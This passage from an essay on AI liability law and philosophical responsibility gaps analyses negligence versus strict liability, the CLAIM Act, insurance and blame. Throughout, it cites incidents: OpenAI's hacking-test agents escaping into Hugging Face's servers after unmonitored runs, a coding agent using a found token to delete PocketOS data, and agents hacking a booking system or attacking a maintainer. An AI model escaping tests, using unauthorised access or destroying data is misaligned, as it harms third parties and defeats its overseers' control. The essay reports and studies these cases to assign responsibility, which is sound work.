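| 2 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,000 | –$1,000 |
| 4 | $1,500 | $500 | –$2,500 |
| 5 | $500 | –$500 | –$3,500 |

The developer monitors its runs under either rule. Under negligence, a developer that monitors is not liable for the remaining $3,000 of harm, so it does four runs. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm and stops after two. If strangers' losses count as much as the developer's gains, four runs produce a net benefit of $4,500 and two runs produce $8,000. To limit the developer to two runs under negligence, a court would have to know what each run was worth to the developer.

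Shavell's model also shows a drawback of strict liability. A victim who can always recover in full has less reason to take precautions or avoid danger, as seems to have happened in the coal mines. Courts can partly correct this by reducing the damages of careless victims. Hugging Face would still have good reasons to secure its servers, since most hackers are criminals who will never compensate it.

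### The CLAIM Act

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. Taken literally, this describes strict liability. But Bessent was defending existing law, which some legal experts doubt is strong enough (Eastland 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Weil (2026) shares their doubt in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*.

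Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed something closer to Bessent's words. According to Targeted News Service, on 7 October 2026 she released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, a version meant for comment before a member formally introduces a bill. Stanciuc reports that the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, and Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them. The Hawley–Murphy bill, by contrast, would let a developer avoid liability by showing that it had reasonable safeguards.

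Under such a rule, Hugging Face would only need to show that OpenAI's agents broke in and what the break-in cost to win compensation from OpenAI. The alert of 27 June, the restart and the missing monitors would no longer matter, except perhaps to a claim for punitive damages.

The PocketOS case is harder. The rental firms that lost bookings are plainly third parties, but PocketOS was using the agent itself. Anthropic, which trained the model, and Cursor, which built the agent around it, could also each claim not to be the relevant developer. PocketOS had left the access token where the agent could reach it. If the developer alone pays, as Litton alone paid for an accident in Ford's plant, a deployer has less reason to protect its tokens. Giving the developer a right to recover part of the money from a careless deployer would fix this.

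There is still a good case for letting the victim sue the developer first. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* questions whether individuals and small businesses with little technical expertise should bear all the risks of errors they could not have anticipated. A developer can also change the model for every customer at once, whereas each deployer can only protect itself.

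### Whether strict liability would discourage useful AI

According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, fears that state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Supporters of strict liability usually answer that a company should not engage in an activity if it cannot pay for the harm the activity causes and still make a profit.

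That answer overlooks the benefits of a developer's work that go to others. In the example of the test runs, suppose the third run would also teach other developers something worth $2,000 to them. The run would then be worth $5,000 in total and cost $4,000, so it should go ahead. Under strict liability the developer would cancel it, because its own gain would be only $3,000. Tests for dangerous abilities also benefit outsiders, and the July intrusion happened during such a test.

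But it does not follow that the people the test harms should pay for those benefits. If the public gains from safety testing, the government can subsidise it, and Hugging Face can still recover its costs. The objection is stronger if nobody will subsidise the testing. Protecting small developers is easier, because lawmakers can limit strict liability to the largest ones, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill does.

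AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* warns that judges without deep technical expertise could shape the development of AI in unintended ways. This is a better argument against negligence than against strict liability. In a negligence case, the judge has to decide which safeguards a reasonable developer would have used. Strict liability leaves that choice to the developer, and the judge decides what caused the harm and what it cost. Design-defect claims are an exception, since they involve comparing alternative designs.

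### Defendants who cannot pay

Liability deters and compensates only up to the value of the defendant's assets. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets runs an agent that has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the start-up can lose at most $20 million, so its own expected loss is only $20,000 a year. It would not buy a $100,000 safeguard that removed the risk. Strict liability does not change this, and the victims would recover at most 2% of their losses.

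Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy when the liable party cannot afford to pay. Britain's 1897 Act did not require employers to insure, so a worker could win an award against a bankrupt employer and collect little or nothing. Governments later made insurance compulsory for employers and motorists. An insurer that will have to pay also has a reason to inspect the business, demand precautions and charge more for dangerous work. Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance is unlikely to encourage precautions in this way without liability, since few companies will pay to insure losses that fall on somebody else.

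Insurers may not want to cover harm caused by automated systems. They have few past accidents to base prices on, and copies of one model could fail in thousands of companies on the same day. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies.

Nuclear power offers a partial precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American reactor site must carry private insurance, now $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators contribute to a pool, which brings the total to around $16 billion. Liability is capped at that total, and Congress would have to decide what to do about any remaining damage. Like workers' compensation, the Act makes payment to victims more certain and limits what companies owe. A similar pool for frontier AI developers would give each of them a strong interest in how carefully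 the others behaved.

The worst harms would cost more than any compensation pool could pay. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that existing tort law does not adequately deter very large harms. In a 2024 paper, he proposes charging for them in advance, through punitive damages when an AI system does modest harm but could easily have done much worse. Suppose that for every thousand escapes that cause little damage, one causes $50 billion of damage, which no developer could pay. A court would then add $50 million to the award in each minor case.

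This would give developers the right incentive if anyone knew the figures, but they would be guesses. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, so a $50 million punitive award for a small loss would probably need a statute authorizing it, and courts might still strike it down.

### Losses that are only financial

The traditional strict liability rules mostly concern injury and physical damage, but AI agents often cause other kinds of harm. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Yao discusses a coding agent that published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

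Courts limit claims for financial loss because such losses can spread without obvious end. If an agent took down a payment network for a day, every shop in the country and its suppliers might lose sales. Strict liability for all those losses could bankrupt a careful company over a single error.

The July case does not raise this difficulty, since Hugging Face was the direct victim and could add up what it spent investigating and rebuilding. A statute could cover the costs of those whose systems the agent entered, but not their customers' losses. The American hacking statute already uses a similar definition of loss, which includes the cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring data. The rental firms in the PocketOS case would still have to rely on their contracts.

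### Whether machines should be an exception

American law does not normally make people pay for harm their machines cause unless they were at fault. In 1907 a claimant asked a Georgia court to treat cars like ferocious animals. The court refused, saying that people had to fear "the ferocity of those who drive them" rather than that of the cars. Lawyers for AI companies can argue that AI agents are also widely used machines, and that negligence law has worked well enough for cars, lifts and power saws.

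Germany has held the keepers of cars strictly liable since 1909, and Britain makes the owners of aircraft pay for damage their aircraft cause on the ground, without proof of negligence. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer of a self-driving car to compensate people the car injures while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, but the victim does not have to wait for that dispute to end.

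The Georgia court's reasoning also supports the AI companies less than it seems to. Negligence worked for cars because there was a driver whose conduct a jury could judge. When an agent chooses its own way to reach a goal over several days, no person is controlling it as a driver controls a car. The jury has to judge much earlier decisions about training, access and monitoring that the victim may be unable to discover.

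## Whether a deployer who intended no harm deserves blame

Under strict liability, a company may have to pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. Whether it deserves blame is a separate, moral question. Blaming someone means resenting or criticising them for what they did, which is fair only if they were at fault.

A deployer who intended no harm can still deserve blame, since most people blame a drunk driver who never meant to hit anyone. The deployer has a stronger excuse if nobody could control or foresee what the machine would do.

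### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, turned this excuse into a general argument:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. Nobody has that much control over what a learning machine does.
3. So nobody is responsible for what it does.

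Matthias explained that the manual for an ordinary machine divides responsibility between the user and the maker. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns the house down, they are responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

A learning machine can change the rules it follows, so no manual can list everything it will do. Matthias imagined a robot dog that nobody programmed to gallop, but that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. He also described a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting so long that he misses his meeting.

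Matthias gave several reasons why makers cannot solve this by being more careful. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors. An agent may also act where its maker cannot see it, so the maker finds out too late.

Learning during operation is less relevant to an agent like the one at PocketOS, which relied on a model that its developer had already trained. But nobody could have predicted the deletion by inspecting the model's parameters, and it took only nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to intervene.

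In a footnote, Matthias conceded that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. He called this "a different point", but it weakens his conclusion considerably, because most complaints against deployers are about earlier decisions of this kind. He was also less inclined to excuse companies by 2023, when he told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

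### Sparrow's bomber

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow considered who could fairly stand trial instead:

- **The programmers** would be responsible if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. And the more autonomous it is, the less they can predict its choices. Sparrow compared them to parents whose children have grown up.
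- **The commanding officer** who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place. But the aircraft chooses its own targets, and Sparrow thought that at some point it would be unfair to hold the officer responsible for those choices.
- **The aircraft** cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it. But Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines.

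The comparison of the programmers to parents is weak. Parents stop being responsible for what their children do because the children become responsible for themselves. The aircraft never becomes responsible for itself, so the comparison gives no reason to excuse the programmers.

### Danaher's retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher accepted in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that strict liability or insurance could compensate the victims of robots, but he was more interested in punishment. He argued that people who suffer harm also tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves to be punished. He expected robots to cause more harm as they do more, often when neither they nor their makers deserve punishment. Danaher counted intent, recklessness and gross negligence as grounds for this kind of blame, but not ordinary negligence.

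The result is a gap between people's desire to punish someone and the lack of anyone who deserves it. Danaher acknowledged that someone who believes in retribution might see nothing wrong with this, since nobody who deserves punishment escapes it. But he worried that people might punish a scapegoat, such as an operator in a moral crumple zone, or lose confidence in the rule of law. The gap could also help those who want criminal law to rely less on retribution.

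One proposal would make senior managers responsible for their robots, as commanders are for their troops. If the law made this clear in advance, managers would be fairer targets for blame, but it would still be hard to justify punishing one who had taken every precaution.

### Careless people and unpredictable machines

Alexander and colleagues note that some scholars believe responsibility gaps already exist for today's AI systems. Königs (2022) challenged people who believe in such gaps to say when they occur, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He described an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate or reduce the risks. She cannot control or predict what it does, but she is clearly to blame when it injures bystanders.

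People who believe in a responsibility gap must either claim that the vehicle's autonomy excuses the deployer's carelessness, which is very hard to accept, or admit that a gap can arise only where people were careful. Sparrow seems to admit the latter, since he would hold negligent programmers responsible.

Königs' argument applies to the July case. If OpenAI was careless to restart its tests without monitors, the people who made that decision deserve some blame, no matter how surprising the agents' route into Hugging Face was.

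Some philosophers deny that people deserve blame for negligence, because a negligent person did not notice the risk. Königs replies that this argument, if correct, has nothing to do with the machine's autonomy, because it would equally excuse a builder who forgot to secure a ladder.

### Blame for an earlier decision

A drunk driver who cannot brake in time when a child steps into the road is still to blame, because he chose to drink and then drive. Philosophers call this tracing, because they trace the blame back to a time when the person had control. Tracing contradicts Matthias's first premise if that premise requires control at the moment of harm. Nobody at PocketOS could have stopped the deletion once it had begun, but the company had earlier let the agent work where it could access a powerful token.

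Tracing blame to an earlier choice works only if the person could have foreseen roughly what might follow. The philosopher Manuel Vargas gave the example of a schoolboy who deliberately makes himself obnoxious because he thinks it will attract girls. Years later, as a manager, he is rude to employees he is laying off, without noticing. It seems far-fetched to trace the blame to his decision at school, because no boy of that age would have thought about layoffs.

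A researcher who helped train a general-purpose model long before a stranger connected it to a database may be in a similar position to the schoolboy. The people who approved OpenAI's restart are in a different position, because the company already knew that its agents could get out.

### Control over a risk

Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, rejects Matthias's second premise. In one of his examples, a killer has two captives and switches on a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer controls whether a captive dies, but not which one. Himmelreich argues that a commander who sends an autonomous weapon on patrol is in a similar position. She does not choose the target, but her order creates the risk that something will be bombed, and nothing will be bombed without it.

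In July, OpenAI's staff controlled whether thousands of hacking agents ran, but not whether the agents attacked Hugging Face, some other company or nobody.

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody had any control, but such broad control is easy to have. Someone who orders a parcel controls whether a courier's van might hit a cyclist while delivering it, but nobody would blame the customer if it did. The restart differs in the size of the risk, what the staff knew about it, and how good their reasons were for taking it. Himmelreich would agree, since he treats control as only one condition of responsibility and says that whether the commander is to blame depends on such details.

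### Owing an explanation

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that new technology creates a responsibility gap, because responsibility takes several forms. An action may reflect badly on someone's character, the person may owe others an explanation (philosophers call this being answerable), or the person may deserve blame or punishment.

Himmelreich gives the example of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, although everyone knows the attempt is risky. The climber and one of the rangers die. If the decision was sound, the leader does not deserve blame, but the ranger's family can still expect her to explain the decision and perhaps to apologise. A deployer can be answerable in this way even if it could not have foreseen how the harm would happen.

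Tigard thinks practices of responsibility are flexible enough to include the machines themselves. The confession that the PocketOS agent wrote after the deletion suggests that holding a machine responsible may achieve little.

People may also be unable to give a proper explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI can create four separate gaps in responsibility. The table gives an example of each and applies it to the July case.

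| Gap | What is missing | Example | The July case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | A car crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | No gap if staff were careless |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions and reasons to others | A doctor who cannot explain a diagnosis that she made with AI | Partial, since staff can explain the restart better than the agents' choices |
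| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's AI system | Not relevant, because OpenAI is a private company |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and willing to carry it out | Managers who see only the technical benefits of AI | Possible, since staff let a run continue after an alert |

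A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Strict liability would compensate Hugging Face, but it would not require anyone to explain why the tests had no monitors. A technique that made the agents' choices easier to explain would not help if managers did not think protecting outsiders was part of their job. Closing the gap in active responsibility is the most useful because it can prevent the harm.

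Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that gaps in culpability existed before learning machines. In a large organisation, many people may each contribute a little to a bad outcome. At OpenAI, different people may have assessed the alert, decided which runs to monitor and approved the restart. Each may deserve only a little blame, and the total may seem too small for what happened. The company itself could still deserve criticism for dividing the work so badly that nobody saw the whole danger.

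### A deployer who took every reasonable precaution

Suppose again that a hospital takes every sensible precaution and its AI agent still copies patient files from a clinic's server. Nobody was careless. The harm traces back to the hospital's decision to use the agent, which was reasonable. The hospital also controlled whether to take the risk, but it had good reason to take it. So none of these replies to Matthias shows that the hospital deserves blame.

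The reply about answerability still holds. The clinic's patients can fairly ask why the hospital used an agent, what it did to protect outsiders, and what it will change. The hospital may also have a moral duty to compensate them, which Königs distinguishes from being to blame. The hospital took the risk to benefit its own patients, and the clinic's patients gained nothing from it.

Few real deployers will be in this position, because reasonable care can also mean not using the agent at all.

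If a deployer was that careful, it is debatable whether having no one to blame is a problem. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to bridges, which occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable care. Society accepts this. They add that the risk must be as low as the technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it.

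Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that excusing a careful company assumes an answer to the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. Engineers have had centuries to work that out for bridges, but far less time for AI. The objection is a good reason to doubt a company that says it was careful, but it does not show that a company deserves blame if it really was careful.

Critics also fear that gaps will make people careless. Königs answers that if gaps arise only when people have been careful, nobody can escape blame by being careless. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that accepting that a gap exists while being indifferent to it makes no more sense than speaking of a calamity that bothers nobody. This is mainly a point about what the word "gap" means. Königs could stop using the word and still hold that nobody is to blame for some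 accidents and that society can live with this.

The hospital case is more troubling than a collapsed bridge because the agent behaved like a thief. A person who copied the files would deserve blame, so we feel, perhaps mistakenly, that somebody must deserve it here too. Blaming a hospital that did nothing wrong would not restore the patients' privacy.

Danaher later argued, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), that some responsibility gaps are desirable. In a tragic choice, where every option would wrong someone, as when two patients need the last ventilator, letting a machine decide could spare a doctor a terrible burden. This would not excuse OpenAI's restart, which was not a tragic choice because the company could have waited until it had added monitors.

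### Agent-regret

In a 1976 paper, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel worse about it than any bystander, even someone sitting next to him in the cab. Williams called this feeling agent-regret. It differs from guilt because the driver need not think he did anything wrong. His friends will rightly tell him it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and felt no worse than a passer-by.

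The hospital manager who chose the agent is in a similar position. If she said that the machine caused the harm and thought no more about it, she might be right that she was not to blame, but people could still find her response callous.

The manager is further from the harm than the driver, who was at the wheel. If the agent acted on its own, she is more like a dog owner than a driver. But most dog owners would also want to apologise if their dog got through a sound fence and bit a child.

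A company has no feelings, but its staff can promptly tell the victims what happened, apologise, and help repair the damage, as a decent driver would after an accident. Anthropic's promise to approach repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone" would be a good response to an accident that was nobody's fault. But a careless company could use the same words to pass off its fault as bad luck, like a driver who never had his brakes checked and accepts everyone's sympathy after a crash.

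### Two equally careless deployers

Thomas Nagel, replying to Williams that year, discussed a driver who had not had his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and the brakes fail, the driver will blame himself for a death, but if no child appears, he will have only a minor lapse to regret. He has no control over whether a child appears. Nagel called this moral luck. People constantly blame a person for things beyond that person's control, even though they believe they should not.

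Suppose two firms each leave a powerful access token where a coding agent can find it. At the first firm, the agent runs into a problem, finds the token and uses it to delete the customers' data. At the second, the agent never has a reason to look for it. Both firms made the same decision with the same information, so it is hard to see why one should deserve more blame. Yet only the first firm destroyed anything, and its customers have something to resent that the second firm's customers do not.

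The philosopher Michael Zimmerman suggested that an unlucky person is to blame for more things without being more blameworthy. This seems right. Both firms deserve the same criticism for leaving the token there, but only the unlucky one owes an apology and compensation for lost data. Similarly, a developer that ran hacking tests as carelessly as OpenAI, but whose agents happened not to get out, would deserve as much blame, though it would probably get none because nobody would hear about it.

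Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery tested people's views on moral luck in 2019. When participants compared a lucky and an unlucky person side by side, the vast majority judged them equally blameworthy. When separate groups each read about only one of them, those who read about the unlucky person were harsher, apparently because they thought the harm had been more likely. The outcome affected how much punishment people wanted more than how much blame they assigned.

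These results support the view that the two firms deserve equal blame, since people who saw both cases tended to agree with it. They also suggest that someone who reads about a single AI accident will probably overestimate how careless the deployer was.

### Experiments on blaming machines

People blame AI systems, sometimes more than the user. Carro and Lagnado found this in the case of an AI that hacked bank accounts to make money.

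Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha reported two experiments in 2021, each with 200 people. Participants read about bail decisions involving either a person or an AI system. They blamed the AI and the person to a similar degree for the same task, and expected both to justify their decisions. But they assigned more responsibility to the person when asked about current duties and future conduct.

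Lima and other colleagues surveyed 3,559 people in two further studies, also published in 2021. Many wanted to punish automated systems, though they did not think the systems had mental states. They also did not expect the punishment to deter anyone or achieve retribution. This partly supports Danaher, because people did want to punish. But they wanted to punish the machine, which he thought would not deserve it.

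Sometimes people are more lenient towards the machine. In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published studies about a car that killed a pedestrian while a person and an automated system shared control. Participants put more blame on whichever one had made a mistake, but if both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. This does not necessarily contradict Carro and Lagnado, because a driver who is supposed to be watching the road has made a mistake, while a user who asks an AI to make money may not have.

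Danaher describes older experiments in which seemingly irrelevant details affected blame. In a 2006 study by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds, people held a delivery robot more responsible when it was more autonomous, and assigned less blame when it explained what it was doing. A 2004 study by Hinds and colleagues found that people held robots less responsible the less human the robots looked.

Experiments like these can show how jurors or the public are likely to react, and whether Danaher's predictions about punishment are realistic. But most people could be wrong about who deserves blame, so the experiments cannot settle that question. A hospital that took every precaution, for example, would not become blameworthy just because 80% of participants said it was.

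Some philosophers would give people's reactions more weight. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the debate about AI repeats an older one about the significance of "reactive attitudes", Peter Strawson's term for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. In a 1962 lecture, Strawson argued that holding people responsible is closely connected to these attitudes. But he also thought that people should give up their resentment when they learn, for example, that someone stepped on their hand by accident. Someone who resents a deployer should likewise be willing to reconsider after learning how careful it was.

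Reactions that depend on a robot's appearance deserve much less weight, and companies might exploit them. Danaher warned that a manufacturer could make its robots look more human so that people would blame the robots instead of the company.
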